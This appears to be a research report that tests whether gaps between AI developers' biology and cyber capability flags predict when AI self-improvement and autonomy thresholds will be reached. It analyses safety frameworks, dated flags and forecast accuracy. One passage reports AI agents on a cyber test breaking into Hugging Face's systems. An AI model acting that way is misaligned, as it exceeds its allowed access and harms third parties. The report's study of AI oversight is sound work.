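# Predicting when AI autonomy and AI research thresholds arrive from the gap between biological and cyber warnings

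## Thresholds, flags and the measure of task length

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that name in advance the abilities they would consider dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. When a company concludes that one of its models has such an ability, or that it can no longer rule this out, it says so publicly and tightens its safeguards. The serious warnings about biology came some months before those about cyberattack. The policies also cover working toward long-term goals without supervision and doing AI research, two abilities that affect how fast AI develops and how much control people keep over it. If warnings arrive in a regular order, the gap between the first two might help predict when the others will come.

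### Why developers write thresholds down early

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies built on capability thresholds, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the three policies that matter most here.

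Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat interfaces and the risks in question mostly lay ahead. Anthropic (2026) describes that version as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Because the condition was written down early, staff knew what they would have to build before they could launch. Anthropic credits this pressure for its automated filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research group on AI governance, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level.

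Forecasting has been part of OpenAI's plan since the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which gives its purpose as tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer that could predict when it would reach its next threshold would know how much time it had.

### How the three frameworks grade ability

OpenAI's first framework had four tiers, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and allowed the company to release models rated Medium or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two, on the grounds that the lower ones played no part in its decisions. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of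 billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a High model gives a novice real help in creating a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model requires safeguards before release, and a Critical model also requires them during development.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the two discarded tiers were useful because they placed every model on a rough scale from no danger to critical danger. That seems right for forecasting, since a forecaster can use Medium ratings to see that a line of models is approaching High. With only the top two tiers, the forecaster may see nothing until the warning itself.

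People also decide the rating. Under OpenAI's procedure, reaching a preset score on an automated test suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, weighs the results against other evidence and can ask for deeper study. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

Anthropic originally used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of safeguards tied to a level of model capability, and deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the labels only for safeguards already in place. For more capable models, it has a table of thresholds, each paired with the company's own plans and the safety argument it thinks any developer at that point should be able to make.

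Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds" for the Critical levels, which are meant to trigger while a model is still approaching the level and before the next full assessment.

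The three policies do not cover the same ground:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High and Critical | Two thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons | One Tracked and one Critical level |
| Cyberattack | High and Critical | No threshold | One Critical level |
| Autonomous operation | Under study, no tiers | No separate threshold; one element of a threshold on misaligned systems | No separate threshold; a Tracked level for stealth and awareness of surroundings |
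| AI research | High and Critical | One threshold | Two Critical levels |

Two of these cells complicate extrapolation. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it does not provide a gap between biology and cyber in the strict sense, whatever it has announced about its models' hacking skills. None of the three has a threshold for autonomous operation as such, so there is no agreed event for a forecast of "the autonomy date" to predict.

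The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, noting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would rework its framework to suit more capable models.

### Ability, detection and flag

A flag is a developer's dated public statement that it treats a model as having reached a threshold. The date of the flag can be far from the date on which the ability appeared.

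Suppose a company finishes training a model in early March. With the right tools, the model could already break into well-defended networks, but nobody knows this because the company's standard tests give it poor tools and it fails them. In late May a tester builds better tools and the model succeeds. The safety committee asks for a second round of tests, and the company publishes its finding in early July, along with the product. The flag is therefore dated July, although the model had the ability in March and the company detected it in May.

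Now suppose the same company's biology flag, a year earlier, came only one month after the ability did. Because the cyber flag was four months late, the time between the two flags overstates the time between the two abilities by three months. If every flag were four months late, the gaps would be correct. They are wrong when delays differ between domains, and there is good reason to think they do.

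A flag can follow detection very quickly or take weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a conclusion that the company had reached the night before about Astra, a model then unreleased. Anthropic's policy allows the company 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than earlier models.

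The step from ability to detection is harder to see from outside. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques keep drawing out more. For biology and cyber, a determined attacker might also try harder than the company's testers did. But Google DeepMind does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so there it can look at its own rate of progress as well as test results. That probably makes a model's ability to speed up AI research harder to miss, although nobody can measure a speed-up until it has happened.

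Flags can also come early. A developer raises a precautionary flag when it cannot rule a capability out but has no definitive evidence that the model has it. OpenAI's August statement on Astra was precautionary. In *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold for cyber. In this case, using the precautionary date instead of the firm one changes the record by less than a month.

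The evidence in biology has been much less clear. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they end. A precautionary flag in biology therefore marks the point at which quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low. The ability itself may have come later, by an unknown amount of time.

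AI research seems to be heading the same way. In a February note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company told investors it had met a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models, while stating in the document accompanying its newest release that this model had not met it. The company therefore announced that it had met the threshold before it had released a model that did.

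### Lags and the length of tasks

A lag is the calendar time between the first flag in one domain and the first flag in another, for the same developer and at the same tier. The tier must match because the time from a High flag in biology to a Critical flag in cyber would reflect a difference in severity as well as a difference between domains.

The simplest way to forecast from a lag is equal-gap extrapolation, which adds the last lag to the date of the last flag. If a developer flagged biology in January and cyber in August, the lag is seven months and the next flag is predicted for March of the following year. The method uses only the two dates and no information about how models changed between them.

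Predicting when thresholds will arrive from the gap between earlier warnings requires some assumption about how AI progresses. The usual assumption is that models improve along a single scale of general capability, on which the thresholds of different domains can be placed. The lag between two thresholds is then shorter when models improve faster and longer when the thresholds are farther apart on the scale. In this report, "compression" means that lags get shorter in calendar time as general capability rises, and "stretching" means that they get longer.

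Estimating how fast AI capabilities are improving requires a measurement that researchers can repeat with each new model. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The same model will have a shorter horizon at an 80% success rate.

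The doubling time is the calendar time in which the frontier time horizon, meaning that of the best models available, doubles. If growth is steady, the wait for a longer horizon follows directly:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

In a hypothetical example, task length rises from two hours to 32 hours, which is four doublings. This would take two years if each doubling takes six months, or one year if each takes three months.

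The formula needs a target length of task, but none of the thresholds in the three current policies specifies one. Only Anthropic has tried to tie a threshold to hours of work. Its early policy tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company decided that autonomy at the level it had first chosen did not require stricter safeguards after all, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing.

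### Two abilities that can come apart

Autonomous operation means pursuing a long-term goal in a real environment without a person directing each step. AI research automation means AI doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, from assisting them to fully replacing them. People often discuss the two together, and OpenAI's first framework put them in one category, Model Autonomy. The 2025 version separated them, partly because they need different tests.

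If an AI agent ran a small online shop for a year without instructions, finding suppliers, answering customers, paying its bills and moving to a new host when the old one closed its account, it would clearly be operating autonomously. It might still be useless at designing a machine learning experiment.

The reverse case is a model that works only in short bursts. It writes the training code, finds the bug and suggests the next experiment, then stops until a researcher gives it another task. A laboratory using many such models might develop AI twice as fast, even though a person chooses every step.

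The thresholds for autonomy and AI research are less distinct at higher capability levels. A system that replaced an entire research staff would have to plan and carry out months of work by itself, so it would also be autonomous. But a model could cross a lower AI research threshold while still needing constant direction.

### The argument

This report tests the argument that the lag between biological and cyber warnings, combined with the doubling time for task length, can predict when models will reach the thresholds for autonomous operation and AI research automation. The cyber warnings came months after the biological ones. The argument assumes that models rise along one scale of general capability, and that the later thresholds lie further up that scale. It also assumes that the length of task models can complete grows at a known rate, which indicates how fast they are rising.

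## The dated record of flags, 2024 to 2026

Of the three developers, only OpenAI has flagged biology, cyber and AI research at the same tier, so most of the usable dates come from its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The table lists the first flag in each domain at each OpenAI tier, followed by the nearest equivalents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI calls its AI research category "AI self-improvement," and its biology category also covers chemical weapons.

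| Developer and tier | Domain | Date | Model | Basis | Time since the tier's previous flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medium | Biology | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Rated Medium | – |
| OpenAI, Medium | Autonomy | 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Rated Medium | 141 days |
| OpenAI, Medium | Cyber | 25 February 2025 | deep research | Rated Medium | 25 days |
| OpenAI, High | Biology | 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Precautionary | – |
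| OpenAI, High | Cyber | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Precautionary | 203 days |
| OpenAI, High | AI self-improvement | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | "Determined" | 285 days |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Firm, after a precautionary flag on 7 August | – |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biology | Not reached | – | – | Undefined |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI self-improvement | Not reached | – | – | Undefined |
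| Anthropic | Biology | 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Precautionary | – |
| Anthropic | Cyber | No threshold | – | – | Undefined |
| Anthropic | AI research | November 2026 | None released | Expected from future models | About 18 months |
| Google DeepMind, alerts | Cyber | By June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Approaching the Critical level | – |
| Google DeepMind, alerts | Biology | August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Approaching the Critical level | More than a month |

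### Two gaps at OpenAI's High tier

OpenAI's first High flag came with the launch of ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and use a user's connected accounts. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High. By OpenAI's later account, its models were still approaching the threshold in June, at most seven weeks earlier.

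OpenAI raised the cyber flag 203 days later, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) again reports no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but says OpenAI could not rule it out. OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology, as it had other recent models, and rated it below High in AI self-improvement.

A released model first reached High in self-improvement 285 days after the cyber flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes its main finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI is deploying externally that meets the threshold. This second gap is 40% longer than the first, and the self-improvement flag came 488 days after the biology flag.

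The 40% figure depends heavily on the date chosen for the cyber flag. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialized product, and the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability came four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Dating the flag from that launch, on 5 March, makes the gaps 231 and 257 days, so the second is only 11% longer. The February date is right for a record of first flags, but a difference that mostly disappears when one date moves by a month is weak evidence of a trend.

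OpenAI's launch schedule also limits how precisely anyone can date the High thresholds. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was below High in self-improvement, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was above it 75 days later. Among released models, the crossing therefore happened between 210 and 285 days after the cyber flag. GPT-6.2 Sol, launched on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra, is still below High in self-improvement, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models have the same cyber and biology ratings. If OpenAI had launched only Sol that day, there would have been no self-improvement flag.

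### Whether an internal model got there first

The phrase "first model we are deploying externally" allows for an earlier model that OpenAI did not deploy externally. OpenAI did not use that qualifier for cyber at the Critical tier, calling Astra the first model it was designating at that level.

The public ratings contain no earlier self-improvement flag. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, then all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), and then GPT-6 Astra below High. But these ratings cover only released models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before a High-rated model is released, so a model that stays inside the company could meet the threshold without a launch document recording it.

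OpenAI certainly used the GPT-6.2 models internally before the flag, as Mowshowitz notes. It therefore had a model with High self-improvement capability for at least a short time before 17 November, whether or not it had completed the assessment. The date when internal use began is missing, though it matters more than the launch date for working out when AI began to speed up OpenAI's research.

OpenAI's response to cyber risks may also have delayed the self-improvement flag. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its training systems. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, might well have come out sooner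 without the pause. The 285 days therefore probably include some time that OpenAI spent on security rather than capabilities.

OpenAI also changed its self-improvement tests, introducing a new set with GPT-5.6 because models were nearing the maximum score on one older test and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. The February rating of GPT-5.3-Codex therefore predates the tests that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra in September.

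### How firm the High flags are

OpenAI has never clearly replaced its precautionary biology flag with a firm one. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), more than a year after ChatGPT agent, the company still treats its strongest model as High in biology as a precaution. It bases this on four tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack. Each has a preset score, or indicative threshold, for High:

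| Test | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Fixing published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it trains its models to decline some of these questions, which can hide what they know. Astra passes three of the four thresholds this way, but it passes the tacit knowledge test only because of the adjustment. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to show differences between strong models. It adds that laboratory studies of how much AI helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion." The biology flag could turn out to be a year or more early, or OpenAI could withdraw it.

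The summary language in a system card is a poor guide to how firm a flag is. OpenAI's September summary said it had "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology, but the detailed section calls that rating precautionary. OpenAI used "determined" again in November for self-improvement, and the word alone doesn't show that this flag is firm. The flag still looks firmer than the one for biology, because the passage Mowshowitz quotes doesn't mention precaution and OpenAI had been willing to rate every earlier model below the self-improvement threshold rather than leave the matter open.

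Counting only firm findings would change the order at the High tier. Cyber would come first, no later than 1 September 2026, since a model that meets the Critical cyber threshold also meets the High one. Self-improvement would come at least 77 days later, if the November flag is firm. Biology would have no firm date. The usual order, with biology well ahead of cyber, holds at this tier because OpenAI was cautious about biology when the evidence was unclear.

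### Cyber comes first at the Critical tier

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as preliminary. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats that Astra was the first model to reach this level.

The High flags all came with product launches, but OpenAI announced this Critical flag while the model was still in development, because its framework requires Critical safeguards during development too. A Critical date is therefore likely to be closer to the moment of detection than a High date, which would make the step from High to Critical look a little shorter than it was. By the published dates, that step took 208 days in cyber, almost the same as the 203 days between the High flags for biology and cyber.

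In biology, OpenAI does not think its models have reached Critical. It gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of biological design and prediction, and the model scored below the indicative threshold on each. On a protein function test, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, where the threshold is 0.75, Astra scored 0.42, a separate version of Astra that does not refuse requests scored 0.45, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.43. Astra also made no progress on predicting which altered virus shells would package successfully, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, compared with 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

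These thresholds are rough. OpenAI writes that they are difficult to set for the three newest tests and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. But at least on the coronavirus test, the conclusion would change only if the thresholds were far too high. Mowshowitz sees only a small net improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra on the Critical-level biology tests and doubts, without much confidence, that the GPT-6.2 models deserve that designation.

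At the Critical tier the order is reversed, with OpenAI flagging cyber before biology. By 17 November, cyber had been ahead for 77 days, and the lag will keep growing until OpenAI flags biology. A model can reach the cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. One plausible reason for the lag is that this work happens entirely on computers, while OpenAI's list of bottlenecks in biology includes laboratory work and operations as well as design.

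On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cyber, High in biology and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI flagged the Critical threshold in cyber 77 days before it flagged the High threshold in self-improvement. A model can evidently reach Critical in one area before it has reached High in all the others.

### The discarded Medium tier

OpenAI used its first framework until April 2025. Under that framework, in the o1-preview system card published in September 2024, it rated the model Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It rated the model Low for both cyber and autonomy.

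Autonomy was the next domain to reach Medium, with o3-mini at the end of January 2025. OpenAI attributed that rating to better coding and research engineering, but noted that the model still did poorly on tests of the real machine learning research needed for self-improvement. Cyber followed with deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February and published the system card with the Medium rating on 25 February. Autonomy reached Medium 25 days before cyber, or two days before if one uses the launch date.

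Biology preceded cyber by 166 days at Medium and 203 days at High. These gaps are fairly close, and they are the best support in the record for a stable lag between the two domains. The autonomy date is much less useful because OpenAI has since split that category and left autonomous operation without a High tier. Treating the o3-mini rating as an early self-improvement flag would also be a mistake, given how the model performed on the research tests.

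### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI first flagged a model as High for biology. Like OpenAI's flag, this was a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two developers became unable to rule out the risk at about the same time, which suggests that the timing depended more on the models and the available tests than on how cautious either company was.

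Anthropic has no cyber flag to compare with its biology flag, because its policy has no cyber threshold. The lag from biology to AI research is about 18 months if we count Anthropic's statement to investors in November 2026, reported by Zinner, that it had met its AI research threshold. That is close to the 16 months at OpenAI, but the similarity means little because Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice in 2026, and the version it said it had met was not the one in force when it flagged biology. The statement also did not concern a released model, so strictly this lag is undefined too.

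Google DeepMind's dates are for its alerts, which come earlier in the process than an OpenAI flag. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert by June 2025, when the company thought later versions might reach the level within months. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in August.

Google DeepMind therefore flagged cyber more than a month before biology, in the same summer that OpenAI flagged biology. OpenAI did not flag cyber until half a year later. The seven-month wait between biological and cyber warnings applies only to OpenAI's High tier. At Medium the wait was about five and a half months, and at Critical the order is reversed.

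## What two dates can and cannot predict

By 5 February 2026, OpenAI had raised High flags in biology and cyber, 203 days apart, and AI self-improvement was the only High threshold its models had not reached. Equal-gap extrapolation adds 203 days and predicts a self-improvement flag on 27 August 2026. The flag came on 17 November, 82 days after the predicted date. How much that error matters depends on the method's assumptions and on how precisely a flag dates when a model reached the threshold.

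### Four assumptions behind one date

A forecaster who predicts 27 August has to accept four things:

1. General capability is a single scale, and the thresholds for biology, cyber and self-improvement each have a place on it.
2. Self-improvement lies as far above cyber as cyber lies above biology.
3. Models climb the scale at a steady rate.
4. Each flag follows the underlying ability after about the same delay.

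Let θ₁ be the place of the biology threshold on the scale, θ₂ the place of the cyber threshold, and g the number of points that models gain per day. The wait between the two crossings is then:

lag = (θ₂ − θ₁) ÷ g

We can observe only the lag between the two warnings. A lag of 203 days could mean that the thresholds are 203 points apart and models gain one point a day, or that they are 20 points apart and models gain about a tenth of a point a day. From the lag, we can therefore calculate only the ratio of the distance between the biology and cyber thresholds to the speed of progress.

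Self-improvement has its own place on the scale, θ₃, which does not appear in the formula. If growth is steady:

next lag = last lag × r, where r = (θ₃ − θ₂) ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁)

Equal-gap extrapolation sets r to 1, which puts the flag in August 2026. If self-improvement were half as far above cyber as cyber is above biology, the flag would have been due in mid-May 2026, and if it were three times as far, in October 2027. The two dates available in February fit all three cases equally well. They therefore don't support setting r to 1, though that might be a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about the distance. OpenAI wrote its High thresholds to mark levels of harm, so it would be a coincidence if they were evenly spaced in difficulty.

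Adding the third date doesn't determine r. The 285 days from cyber to self-improvement are 1.4 times the 203 days from biology to cyber, so r is 1.4 if growth was steady. If models improved 50% faster in the second period, r is 2.1. If the distances were equal, growth must have slowed by 29%. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measurement of growth, such as the time horizon.

The formula gives no date at all for autonomous operation, which has no High tier and therefore no θ.

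### How the August prediction did

The prediction was too early, though perhaps not by much. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, a week after the predicted date, and was still below High in self-improvement. OpenAI reports that it scored 78%, below the company's indicative threshold for High, on a test of debugging real research experiments. The original bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The first released model to reach High came between 7 and 82 days after the predicted date.

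The launch calendar explains much of the apparent error. OpenAI has raised its High flags when launching products, and its flagship launches that summer and autumn fell on 9 July, 3 September and 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the July models below High in self-improvement. If Astra had done a little better in September, the same method and the same two dates would have predicted the flag to within a week. Instead, the flag came in November, and the prediction was off by 82 days.

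Suppose a forecaster knew only that the next lag would be between a quarter of the last one and four times as long, with each proportional change equally likely. The flag would then have about a 31% chance of falling within 82 days of the equal-gap date. Even a theory that guaranteed an error this small would therefore be favored over this forecaster's assumptions by only about three to one. A September flag would have been somewhat stronger evidence, but weaker than a one-week error suggests, because it would have covered any crossing since the July launch, which had about an 11% chance under the same assumptions.

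OpenAI's discarded Medium tier provides another test. Biology reached Medium on 12 September 2024 and autonomy followed 141 days later, so equal-gap extrapolation would have predicted the cyber flag for 21 June 2025. It came on 25 February, 116 days earlier. The second gap was 0.18 times the first at Medium and 1.4 times the first at High. OpenAI has since split up the autonomy category, so the Medium result deserves less weight, but two errors of this size in opposite directions are a reason to doubt the exact dates this method produces.

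Reusing a lag for the same two domains has a slightly better record. Cyber trailed biology by 166 days at Medium. Adding that lag to the date of the High biology flag gives 30 December 2025, and the High cyber flag came 37 days later. This method assumes that the High thresholds for biology and cyber are about as far apart as the Medium ones were and that growth continues at a similar rate, but it doesn't require guessing where a third threshold lies. It failed completely at Critical, where it would have put biology first but cyber came first.

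Equal-gap predictions are also very sensitive to the cyber date. The predicted date is the cyber date plus the time from biology to cyber, so moving the cyber date by one day moves the prediction by two. If the cyber date is instead 5 March, when OpenAI launched its first general-purpose model with High cyber safeguards, the prediction moves from 27 August to 22 October and the error falls from 82 days to 26. A forecaster could have defended either cyber date, and the AI systems are the same in both cases.

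### What launch dates leave open

A flag at launch shows only that the crossing happened at some point after the last comparable model that OpenAI rated below High. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) quotes the company's finding that o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, was below High in all three categories. The last model below High in cyber was GPT-5.2-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025). These ratings give a window for each crossing:

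| High threshold | Last model below | First model flagged | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | o3, 16 April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 92 days |
| Cyber | GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 49 days |
| AI self-improvement | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 75 days |

The gap from biology to cyber is between 154 and 295 days. It is shortest if biology crossed on the last day of its window and cyber on the first day of its own. From cyber to self-improvement, the same calculation gives 210 to 334 days. The ranges overlap between 210 and 295 days, so the flags alone do not show that the gap grew.

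The dates suggest that the gap from cyber to self-improvement was longer than the gap from biology to cyber. A later cyber crossing would lengthen the first gap and shorten the second. Allowing for this, the gap from cyber to self-improvement could have been anything from 85 days shorter to 180 days longer than the gap from biology to cyber. If each crossing was equally likely to fall on any day of its window, there is about an 85% chance that the later gap was longer.

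These windows also change the August prediction. In February 2026, a careful forecaster would have given a range instead of a date, because neither of the crossings used in the calculation had an exact date. Equal-gap extrapolation gives a self-improvement crossing between 21 May and 27 November 2026. The actual window, from 3 September to 17 November, lies entirely inside that range. The prediction was therefore correct, but only with a range of more than six months, even before adding any uncertainty about r.

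Launches between the dates in the table could narrow the windows. OpenAI released several models between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of them a flagship. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September, and an update covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October. GPT-6.1 Terra, whose safety report is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out on 26 October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes a fast model that matches GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional computer work at a tenth of the price per token.

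A rating below High for one of these smaller models would be weak evidence of what the company's best model could do. On 17 November, for example, GPT-6.2 Sol was below High while GPT-6.2 Astra was above it. A High rating for a smaller model would have narrowed the window, but OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first such model it was deploying externally. This rules out that possibility, so the window stays at 75 days.

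Besides the launches, the evidence for biology includes OpenAI's June 2025 warning that its models were approaching High. The flag followed in July. If the warning was accurate, the models crossed the threshold no earlier than June, so the gap from biology to cyber was at most 249 days. The ranges for the two gaps then overlap only between 210 and 249 days. If each day is equally likely, the probability that the later gap was longer rises to about 97%.

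The ratings probably moved further apart, but this doesn't show that gaps lengthen as models improve, because the two gaps separate different pairs of thresholds. The self-improvement threshold may be further above the cyber threshold than the cyber threshold is above the biology one. The windows also depend on how accurately OpenAI rated the models' capabilities.

### Flags that move when abilities do not

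OpenAI's High flags for biology and cyber were both precautionary, while its self-improvement flag looks firmer. Suppose caution made the biology and cyber flags 60 days early each. Correcting both dates would leave the gap between them at 203 days but shrink the gap from cyber to self-improvement from 285 days to 225, removing most of the apparent growth. Nobody knows whether 60 days is the right correction. Critical cyber is the only case with both a precautionary and a firm date, and those were 25 days apart.

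Strictness can also change within one domain. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, yet the company had rated o3 below High in biology three months earlier. The biology flag may therefore reflect a change in OpenAI's judgment more than a change in its models. If o3 or an earlier model already had the ability, the biology crossing came before its window opened, and the gap from biology to cyber was at least 246 days and possibly more than 295.

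Too much caution moves the biology flag earlier, and too little scrutiny of o3 moves it later, but these errors do not cancel out. A forecaster cannot correct the date without deciding which error was larger, and the ambiguous biology test results do not settle that.

Strictness also differs between domains. For biology, OpenAI flagged whatever it could not rule out. If it had applied that standard to self-improvement, the flag might have come with GPT-6 Astra in September or even earlier, and the equal-gap date would have looked nearly perfect even though the models were the same.

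### Forecasts that used more than the dates

Some people forecast OpenAI's flags without using lags at all. AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers on AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked about the risk levels in OpenAI's first framework. It had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis written with the survey's organizers, gives the median probability that each level would rise by the end of 2025. The table adds the dates of the flags:

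| Category | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Date of flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 31 January 2025 |
| Cyber | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 25 February 2025 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | No result, as OpenAI dropped the category | – |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 17 July 2025 |

Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet the respondents gave a 35% chance that the autonomy rating would not rise all year. It rose 11 days after the survey closed, and the cyber rating rose 25 days after that.

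The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The three median forecasts that have outcomes score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three forecasts are a tiny sample, and the biology question contributes most of the error. Without it, the score is 0.14.

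Epoch AI attributes the biology miss mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help people without expertise. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks, though that reasoning would have applied to the other categories too. The "Yes" result is not entirely clear. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked biological and chemical risks differently. The July flag was also precautionary, so a respondent who gave 30% because they doubted that models could really help novices may still prove right about the models' ability, even though OpenAI raised the flag.

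The same people forecast some test scores much more accurately. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their largest error among the five tests was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Flags seem harder to forecast than most scores, which makes sense if a flag depends on both ability and a company's judgment of that ability.

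Few people seem to have been interested in forecasting the flags elsewhere. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, a version of the cyber question (*OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*) drew eight forecasters.

OpenAI's own forecasts have held up well. In the deep research system card of February 2025, the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future." It raised the biology flag 142 days later, after releasing o3 without it. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card*, published on 19 November 2025, used the same phrase about High cyber capability. OpenAI repeated the forecast on 18 December for GPT-5.2-Codex and raised the cyber flag on 5 February 2026, 78 days after the November card.

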